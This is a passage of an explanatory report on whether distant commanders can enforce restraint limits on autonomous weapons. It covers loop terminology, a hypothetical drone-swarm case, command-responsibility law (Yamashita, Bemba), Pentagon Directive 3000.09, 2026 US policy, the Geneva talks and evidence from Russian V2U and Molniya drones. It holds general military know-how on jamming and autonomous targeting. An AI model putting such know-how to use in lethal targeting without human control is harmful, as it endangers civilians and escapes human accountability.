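# Whether remote human supervision can enforce restraint limits on autonomous weapons

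## What does it mean to supervise a weapon from a distance?

Remote supervision of a weapon is oversight by a person who is away from the scene of its attacks and learns of them only through communications links, records and reports. Much of military command already works this way. A headquarters sets rules on what its forces may attack, and after they have acted out of its sight, it receives accounts of what they did. With autonomous weapons, sensors and software take over part of the job of following those rules from pilots and gun crews. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a widening gap in time, space and understanding between the human decision to use force and its effects.

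Whether a commander can enforce limits across that gap is largely an empirical question with little direct evidence. Armies publish almost nothing about how autonomous weapons have behaved in combat. Most of what researchers know about supervision at a distance comes from crewed weapons, remotely piloted drones and ground troops.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or target groups that a person has selected, though it may guide itself to them. Both definitions follow *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons.

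A weapon without a pilot is not necessarily autonomous. A remotely piloted drone whose operator picks every target is not autonomous, and a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous even though nobody steers it after launch. The user of an autonomous weapon launches it without knowing which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. The weapon attacks when something in the environment matches what its sensors are set to detect, and Boulanin and colleagues trace the core problem to this trigger.

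The hard cases depend on what counts as a target group. Under the directive, a person can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but a model of tank is only a class, and a weapon that searches for any member of that class is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of how quickly this distinction can blur. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks across the area, it is uncertain whether any person selected those tanks.

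States argued over the same point in Geneva in September 2026, when they agreed on a non-binding text on these weapons. *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a Korean participant's account of the talks in OhmyNews, reports that the ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil and others wanted the words "group of specific targets". Pakistan's delegate feared that the rival wording, "the specific group of targets", could cover any crowd that fits a data profile, so that a weapon choosing its own victims from the crowd would fall outside the definition. The rival wording went into the final text.

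A person and a machine may also share the choice of target within one attack. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India (2026), summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and that its onboard image recognition then picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks. That account is based on wreckage and on Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

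### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, no attack happens until a person orders it. For example, Ukraine's defence ministry says that operators of the country's newer interceptor drones select an incoming Shahed-type drone and give the order, and the interceptor then guides itself to the target.

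With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on many American and allied warships is the usual example. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires on an incoming missile, and the crew can stop the engagement. Boulanin and colleagues would rather keep people in direct control of targeting, but they accept that human reactions may be too slow for defence against missiles.

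When the human is out of the loop, nobody intervenes after launch. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It finds enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. A later example is the Russian V2U, which, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, select and attack targets without an operator.

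These terms are not agreed legal categories and fit the formal definitions only roughly. Just Security matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, because the human's power to stop it does not change what it can do if the human does nothing.

The hardware also doesn't determine whether an operator is in, on or out of the loop. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. A change of settings could put the operator back on the loop. If a weapon needs no approval to fire, link loss, the failure or jamming of communications between the weapon and its supervisor, takes a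 human on the loop out of it until contact returns. Boulanin and colleagues add that an operator who approves the machine's proposals without scrutiny is nominally in the loop, but the weapon is in effect autonomous.

American targeting principles approved in April 2026 describe an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

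### What a restraint limit can restrict

A restraint limit is a rule that a commander sets on lethal force. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, lists limits on the types of target, the duration of the operation, its geographical scope and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out on its own. Boulanin and colleagues also discuss no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places that a weapon must not attack. A commander can widen each entry into a zone by forbidding attacks within a set distance of it.

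A machine can apply some of these limits far more easily than others. A limit on duration needs a clock, and a limit on the number of attacks needs a counter. An area limit depends on a reliable position fix for the weapon, which jamming satellite navigation can prevent. A limit on distance from protected sites also requires the target's position and a current list of those sites. The limit does not cover a clinic that moved into a school basement last week if nobody added it to the list.

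Target type is the most difficult limit. The weapon compares its sensor readings, such as heat, weight, speed, electromagnetic emissions or the shape in a camera image, with a stored target profile. A profile for lorries will match far more civilian objects than a profile for tanks. The law also protects people and objects partly according to what they are doing. Soldiers who surrender beside their vehicle gain protection at once, but the vehicle's heat signature stays the same. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that profiles built on technical features cannot by themselves guard against unlawful attacks. The ICRC (2026) has proposed a treaty rule that would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature and ban those that target people directly.

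A commander's limit is different from the weapon's settings. If the limit is "attack only military vehicles", the corresponding setting might be the minimum score an image classifier must give a vehicle before the weapon attacks it. If a farmer's lorry reaches that score and the drone destroys it, the attack breaks the limit even though the drone worked as its users set it. A breach is an attack that breaks the commander's limit, whatever the settings allowed. A built-in limit is one that the weapon's design or settings apply without a supervisor.

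### Forty drones and one report a day

In a hypothetical case, a unit keeps 40 armed drones on station and replaces those it loses. Together the drones make two attacks an hour. They may attack only military vehicles, only inside a square 10 km on each side, and never within 200 m of a listed protected site. The commander who set these limits is 300 km away and reads one report a day.

"Military vehicles" is a class of target, so these drones are autonomous weapons under the American definition. Members of the unit may be on the loop while their links hold. The commander is not on the loop, because the daily report arrives after the 48 attacks it covers are over. The limits also set no maximum duration or total number of attacks, and because the unit replaces its losses, the operation continues until somebody halts it.

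Some breaches of the three limits would be easier to find than others. Accurate position records would reveal a strike on a truck a kilometre outside the square, or on a tank 150 m from a listed hospital. If a drone hit a bus inside the square, somebody would have to identify what it hit to find the breach, because the location of the strike would be within the limits.

### Before launch, during flight and afterwards

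Before launch, the commander authorises the operation, approves the target profile and the list of protected sites, and fixes the square. He can also change the surroundings to keep civilians out of the weapon's reach. Boulanin and colleagues mention exclusion zones at sea, and barriers and warnings on land. A great advantage of decisions at this stage is that the settings travel with the weapon and keep working if the link fails. But these decisions rest on a forecast, and the longer a drone stays up, the more conditions on the ground may differ from what the commander expected. For this reason, Boulanin and colleagues hold that controls from the design and procurement stages cannot replace judgement about a specific attack.

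During flight, a supervisor can watch the weapon and stop it. This requires a working link, an attentive supervisor, and enough time between target selection and impact. The delay between the supervisor's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. On staffing, Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's rule of thumb that safe operation requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. If each of the 40 drones counts as one vehicle with one payload, the rule gives 40 + 40 + 1 = 81 people. A force that adopts autonomous drones to save personnel is unlikely to assign that many.

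After an attack, the commander can read reports, order a review, punish people, change settings or end the operation. These steps cannot undo the attack, but in an open-ended operation such as the 40-drone one, they can affect later attacks. If a single mission ends before anyone reports on it, they can affect only other missions.

Enforcement across these moments depends on five steps:

- The weapon can apply the limit.
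- Somebody has a chance to intervene when the weapon is about to break it.
- A report of the attack arrives.
- The report is true.
- The response changes what happens next.

The other four steps are needed only because the built-in limit can fail, and reports are needed only because the watcher can fail too. A breach that gets past both leads to a change only if the last three steps all succeed. If each succeeds nine times in ten, given that the one before it has succeeded, the chance of a change is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. At seven times in ten, it falls to 34 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a reporting system with no single glaring fault can still let most breaches pass without a change.

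### Correcting equipment and deterring people

A commander can use a report to enforce a limit through correction, which means changing, restricting or withdrawing a weapon after somebody finds a breach. Suppose the daily report shows that the drones have twice hit farm tractors. The commander can have the target profile narrowed, shrink the square or ground the drones until engineers find the fault. The American directive provides for correction by requiring proof, before a system is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Because the drones share software, a fault in one drone's recognition software is probably present in the other 39 and in every replacement. One repair can fix them all, but until it is made, any of them can repeat the error.

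Reports also enforce limits by deterring people who expect a breach to be found and punished. They cannot deter a drone, which has no expectations and nothing to lose. The UN draft notes that the law of armed conflict places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. But every launch involves people, who load the target profile, enter the protected sites and decide whether to send up a replacement in fog. If they expect a breach to be discovered, they have a reason to check the list again or wait for the weather to clear. Unlike correction, which follows a breach, deterrence can therefore prevent the first one.

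Correcting faults and deterring carelessness also require different information from a report. An engineer needs to know the cause, which may be a poor profile, an outdated list or a false position, and can often repair it without knowing who was to blame. Deterrence requires the name of the person responsible and evidence that they could have acted otherwise. Punishing a careful operator for a hidden software fault does not fix the fault. Deterrence can work even when many breaches stay hidden, if people think the risk of exposure outweighs what they gain by carelessness. The two aims can also conflict, because the people who know most about why an attack went wrong are often the ones whom a truthful report would expose to punishment.

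## What do law and policy require of a distant commander?

The main treaty on the conduct of attacks is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It contains no rule on autonomous weapons or on how close a commander must be to the fighting. It places duties on people who plan an attack, can still stop one, or command the forces involved, wherever they are. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, although the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians.

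### The duty to call off an attack

Under Article 57, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and they may not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack, even one already under way, if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm will be excessive.

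The article does not specify who must do this. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, the distant commander of the 40 drones has no duty to cancel a strike on a bus, because he has the authority to cancel it but learns of it hours too late. A member of the unit who is watching the drone's video has the duty, as long as the video link works. If nobody is watching, it is hard to say who anything could "become apparent" to.

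A commander who reads in a morning report that the drones have been hitting farm tractors can't lawfully ignore it, but what he must do depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole open-ended operation is a single attack, he must suspend it at once. If each strike is a separate attack, the strikes in the report are over and he can no longer cancel them. But leaving the drones in the air is then a decision to make further attacks, and he has to take the precautions that Article 57 demands of anyone who decides on an attack.

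The planning duties also apply to the choice of weapon. If a commander could have used a drone with a working recall link but sends one that nobody can recall, others can judge that choice under Article 57. The standard is what was feasible at the time, which the British declaration defines as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. A commander facing heavy jamming could argue that no recallable weapon would have reached the target. Since 2021, the ICRC has said that states should require effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Such a rule would ensure that someone always has the duty to cancel.

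### Preventing and reporting violations

Article 87 requires states to make their commanders prevent violations of the Geneva Conventions and the protocol, suppress them where necessary, and report them to the competent authorities. A commander who knows that subordinates have committed a violation, or are about to, must act to stop it and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Under Article 86, a superior is also responsible for a subordinate's violation if he knew, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures within his power to prevent or repress it.

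These articles do not cover every breach of a commander's own limits. If a drone destroys a tank a kilometre outside the square, it breaks the commander's limit but violates no treaty. A strike on a bus inside the square may break both the limit and a treaty. When a breach does not also violate the law of war, only the army's own orders and disciplinary code require anyone to report it. A force that built its reporting rules solely around the protocol would therefore miss many breaches that a commander needs to hear about.

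Under both articles, the commander's subordinates in the 40-drone case are the people who set up the drones, watch them, and write the daily report.

### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes. One of its founding cases was the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while they massacred civilians there, including in Manila in early 1945. He argued that the American offensive had cut off his communications with his troops and that he did not know what they were doing. An American military commission sentenced him to death, and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that American forces had worked to destroy Yamashita's control of his army, and that American prosecutors had then charged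 him with failing to control it.

The modern rule is in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective command and control if the crimes resulted from his failure to control those forces properly and two other conditions are met. First, he knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. Second, he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

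The court's most important ruling on distance came in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese rebel movement and commanded its army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003 and murdered, raped and robbed civilians. Bemba spent most of that time at his headquarters in Congo, in contact with his officers by radio and satellite phone. In 2016 a trial chamber convicted him under Article 28 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

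The trial judges found that Bemba knew of the crimes from his commanders, his movement's intelligence service and the press. In response, he set up an inquiry, after which seven soldiers stood trial for pillage, sent a commission to a border town to look for looted goods, and wrote to a UN official about the allegations. The judges held that these steps were grossly inadequate and listed others he could have taken, such as withdrawing the troops earlier or keeping them away from civilian areas.

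On 8 June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority first removed from the case a number of criminal acts that it held to be outside the charges. On those that remained, it found serious errors in the trial chamber's conclusion that Bemba had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures:

- The trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of investigating and punishing crimes as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country.
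- They had not properly addressed his claim that he wrote to the Central African authorities about the allegations.
- They had treated his wish to protect his movement's reputation as a sign that his measures were not genuine.
- They had blamed him for the shortcomings of the inquiries without showing that he was responsible for them.

The majority also rejected the method of comparing the crimes with a list of measures a commander might have taken. A commander need not take every conceivable measure, and a court must ask what was reasonable for him at the time.

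Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański dissented and would have upheld the conviction. They thought the majority had replaced the trial chamber's reading of the evidence with its own, instead of asking only whether a reasonable trial chamber could have reached those findings. The trial record strongly supported upholding the conviction. Bemba had direct contact with officers in the field and authority to discipline them, he had launched inquiries into events across the border, and the troops left when he ordered them to.

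The majority's ruling concerned what a commander could reasonably do once he knew of crimes, and it did not hold that distance excuses him. A drone commander may be able to do more than Bemba in some ways and less in others. Bemba needed witnesses and a foreign government's cooperation to investigate. The drone commander may have position logs and video on his own servers, and he can ground all 40 drones with one order to the unit, so it would be harder for him to argue that he lacked the means to stop further harm. But the wreckage and witnesses may be behind enemy lines, whereas Bemba's investigators could at least travel with his own troops. A court that followed the majority would have to weigh these facts in each case.

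Prosecutors still use Article 28 against commanders far from their targets. In March 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for two Russian officers, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The warrants allege that they ordered or took part in the strikes or, alternatively, that they failed to control their forces properly. Neither man has been tried on these allegations, and Russia rejects the court's jurisdiction.

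### What a commander should know from reports about a machine

The two treaties set different standards of knowledge. Article 86 of the protocol requires that the superior had information. In the Čelebići case, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001, under a similar rule, that a superior is liable only if some information was available to put him on notice, and that failing to seek it was not enough. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard appears to be stricter. In 2009 the pre-trial judges in the Bemba case read it as a form of negligence, which requires a commander to take active steps to learn what his troops are doing. The trial chamber later found that Bemba actually knew, so his conviction did not depend on this reading, and the appeal did not settle it.

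The difference matters to a commander who designs his own reporting system. Suppose he asks for a daily count of vehicles destroyed and never asks what kind they were. Under the narrower standard, he may escape liability because nothing he saw pointed to a violation. Under the broader one, a court could ask why he set up a system that left out the type of vehicle. The answer may depend on what commanders in his position normally ask for, and no such practice yet exists for autonomous drones.

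Test results can also put a commander on notice. Suppose that in trials, one in twenty of the vehicles that the drones' software accepted as military was civilian. With 48 attacks a day, the commander should expect 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 wrong strikes a day. If the errors are independent and the rate is the same in the field, the chance of a day with no wrong strikes is 0.95^48, or about 8.5 per cent, and the chance of five such days in a row is about one in 220,000. A commander who receives five daily reports in a row with no wrong strikes therefore has good reason to think either that the trials exaggerated the error rate or that the reports are wrong. That is enough reason to order a check, even if he doesn't know that any particular strike hit civilians.

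This may still not amount to knowledge of a crime. Command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed one, and the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. If a classifier mistakes a lorry for an armoured vehicle and nobody in the unit realises it, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. The result would differ if an operator saw a bus on his screen and let the drone continue its attack, or deliberately left a hospital off the protected list. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in cases of attacks on civilians, so the outcome might also depend on which court heard the case.

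Critics of autonomous weapons call this an accountability gap. The gap is only partial, because a state remains responsible under the protocol for what its armed forces do, and an army can punish negligence under its own disciplinary law without proving a war crime. A commander who keeps the drones flying after he learns about the tractors may also be liable for his own decision, even without Article 28. But when many subordinates are each slightly at fault, international criminal law gives a distant commander little reason to fear punishment.

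Responsibility is harder to assign when the target group has scattered. Just Security considers it unclear whether a commander who approved an attack on a tank formation could be held responsible if the drone swarm arrives after the formation has dispersed and then violates the law of armed conflict. The group he approved as a target no longer existed when the drones chose their targets.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

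American policy regulates these weapons mainly before they are used. The current public text is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate". The United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the phrase recognises the value of human judgement, but criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 directive.

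The rule on time and area is more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, geographic area and other relevant constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The limit on area was new in 2023, as the US Department of Defense's 2012 version required only a time limit. In the 40-drone case, the rule would require the drones to keep their attacks within the 10 km square, but it would not cap the total number of attacks, because the directive holds the weapon to the commander's intentions and he has set no cap.

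Nothing in the directive requires a human in the loop. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that attack without further operator input, and it provides a route to approve them. Three senior officials must agree before formal development, and three must agree again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Several kinds of weapon can skip this senior review:

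- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships, or deployed drones against incoming attacks, and that engage only objects
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jammers

The 40 drones fit none of these descriptions, so they would need senior approval unless an earlier approval covered them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive expressly excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews.

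The directive contains much less on what happens after fielding. Before approving a weapon for use, officials must verify that monitoring is in place to identify changes in its environment, data or use that could cause failures. Operators must get transparent feedback on the weapon's status, and the relevant personnel must be able to audit its technology and data sources. The senior commanders who run operations must use the weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. These rules would help an engineer correct a faulty weapon, but the directive sets no interval at which a distant commander must hear about attacks and no deadline for grounding a weapon that breaks his limits. A different Pentagon directive, on the law of war programme, governs reports of possible war crimes and applies to every kind of weapon.

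Just Security reads the 2023 policy as not currently authorising the US military to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and it found no reports of such deployments. It adds that the Pentagon has not directly ruled them out. The policy allows such weapons after senior approval, so their absence would depend on what officials have approved so far.

### The 2026 doctrine and the order to rewrite the directive

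The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 goes further than the directive in describing the future of targeting. The doctrine is unclassified but unpublished, and the public knows its contents through a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. A new chapter says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Whatever automated tools commanders use, the doctrine leaves them responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

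The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That describes present practice, but neither the directive nor the reported parts of the doctrine require it. If officials followed the doctrine's forecast, commanders would keep the same responsibility but take part in fewer of the decisions that lead to an attack.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to observe how a system works and what results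 from it, and to correct it when necessary. A weapon whose attacks nobody can observe or learn about would not meet that definition. But the memorandum does not specify how soon the monitoring and correction must happen, so a daily report might be enough.

The memorandum makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. That provision does not cover targeting errors or harm to foreign civilians. The memorandum also does not require a person to approve each attack.

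The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. This directive followed from a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March after it refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier's refusal can be a crude external limit on how a military uses a weapon, and the memorandum would leave that limit to the government alone.

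The 90 days from 5 June ended on 3 September 2026, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the deadline. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon issued the update and what it changed. The 2023 wording is therefore a guide to what American policy required until then and may still require.

Members of Congress were uneasy about the pace. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and whether 90 days allowed enough time for analysis. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, and that American forces could then lose access to bases or airspace abroad. A U.S. Senate bill defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over an autonomous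 or semi-autonomous weapon. This definition could help settle who must answer for a weapon, but it could also put the responsibility on an officer so senior that he would know of individual attacks only through summaries.

### Does anyone monitor the systems after deployment?

A survey by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, offers rare evidence of how well Pentagon projects follow such policies. The GAO questioned ten officials building ten weapons and tools with AI, including systems that identify targets and process surveillance. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The GAO released the results on 14 October 2026, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a republished NPR story, describes them.

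The officials were answering questions about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which encourages real-time monitoring but does not have the force of a Pentagon instruction. Four of them said their projects' requirements did not align with the memo's principles. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo.

Ten officials' answers cannot show how common the problem is, because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and "don't know" does not mean "no". Still, the people who build a system decide what it records and transmits. If they do not plan for monitoring, a commander may later find that the system never collected the information he is supposed to act on.

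The office that manages education on the guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the understaffing and clarify the duties and meeting schedule of the office that oversees AI rules. The Pentagon agreed, but had not made the changes by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

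### The Geneva talks and the positions of states

States have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few determined states can keep a text weak. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons and states must operate them within a responsible chain of human command and control. In 2023 the treaty's expert group added that states should, when necessary, set limits much like those in its 2025 draft. Neither document is binding or includes a procedure for checking compliance.

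The dispute over the phrase "the specific group of targets" in the September 2026 text affects command responsibility as well as definitions. If the text does not cover a weapon that selects targets from a broad group, its new commitments would not apply to the commander who sends that weapon, though he would still have his duties under existing law.

In November 2026 the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews reports that the conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026.

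The ICRC regretted the result. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons as well as those that target people, and restricts the rest. The month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Treaty supporters argue that existing law was written for human decisions and doesn't specify clearly enough how much control a person must keep. They also fear that states will abandon non-binding principles under the pressure of war.

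The United States has long argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons and that a new treaty would be premature. It prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that the main issue is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On that view, an autonomous weapon that reliably follows a commander's limits is better than a crewed one that does not, even if nobody can intervene after launch. American officials have also argued that autonomy can reduce civilian harm by making attacks more accurate.

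Russia also considers existing law sufficient and has voted against General Assembly resolutions on the subject. It accepts that people must keep control, but insists that each state should decide how. Its 2022 submission to the expert group treated direct control by an operator as one of several options, which also included making weapons more reliable and limiting their targets, area and duration of use. These options overlap with what treaty supporters want, but Russia rejects outside rules that would let anyone else judge whether its controls are adequate.

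Ukraine is under attack, and Russian jamming often cuts the links to its drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". But the defence ministry stresses that operators choose the targets of Ukraine's newer interceptors. Ukraine joined the Rome Statute on 1 January 2025, but used a clause that lets a new member refuse, for seven years, the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its nationals. During that period, a Ukrainian commander accused of ignoring war crimes by his drone crews would normally answer to Ukrainian courts.

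## What enforces a limit when the weapon cannot be reached?

In Ukraine, drones often lose contact with their operators shortly before they reach the target. Both armies put jammers beside the vehicles and positions they want to protect, and radio power falls with the square of distance. If an operator and a jammer transmit with equal power, a drone 10 km from the operator and 1 km from the jammer receives the jammer's signal 100 times more strongly. Many drones also fly low as they approach the target, where hills and buildings block the radio path. A supervisor is therefore most likely to lose contact with the weapon when there is most reason to stop it.

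Engineers have responded to jamming with drones that guide themselves. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent, because the drone no longer needs constant manual control and a stable link. At those rates, a unit uses fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. A person may still choose the target, but an army that has fitted a drone with a camera, a computer and recognition software to get through jamming already has most of what it needs to let the drone choose.

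The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. Since then, most of the public evidence that weapons select their own targets has come from the wreckage of two types of Russian weapon.

### What investigators found in the V2U and the Molniya

Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the Russian weapon's first known use in combat to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who had inspected recovered V2Us, estimated that Russia was using up to 30 to 50 a day.

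*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Ukrainian analysts examined V2U drones they had intercepted and found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no communications parts for operator control. The drones also flew through jammed areas, appeared to select targets independently, and coordinated in groups using visual markings. Bondar concludes from this that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

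The "likely" is needed because not every V2U lacks a link. The trade site C-UAS Hub describes one with a modem and a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card, which could let a person fly it by video. The Russians appear to have changed the design over time, so descriptions with and without a link may both be accurate for different batches. Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted by dev.ua, found a single satellite-navigation module and inferred that the drone "probably" navigates by comparing its camera image with stored photographs of the ground. Reports that V2Us have attacked groups of people, including at markets, are harder to assess. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) is a machine-written summary in an incident database.

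The drone that killed three people at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station on 6 July 2026 was a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing type. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation, the reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, each with an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer inside. The article does not mention the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian investigators say that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. They also say that the computer was unencrypted, and that it held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack.

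The investigators inferred that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then picked the object to hit. The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering by radio at the end. But as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone on a preset route would not need an antenna either. The code is better evidence, though it shows only what the software could do, not what it did on 6 July. The point of impact can't confirm that the software chose a target, because the drone never reached the object it was supposedly aiming at. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

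Press accounts differ on how much the drone decided. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* first reports that the drone chose its own final target, and later that it only locked on after an operator had picked one. Part of the confusion may arise because there were two choices to make, which station to attack and which object within it to hit.

If the Ukrainian account is right, nobody could have stopped this drone after launch. The strike is not evidence that a built-in limit failed, because the Russian commander's limits are unknown and the operators seem to have wanted to hit a petrol station. Ukraine has similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then its former defence minister, told the *Times* that Ukraine had tested an autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed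 Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

### What a weapon can do when the link fails

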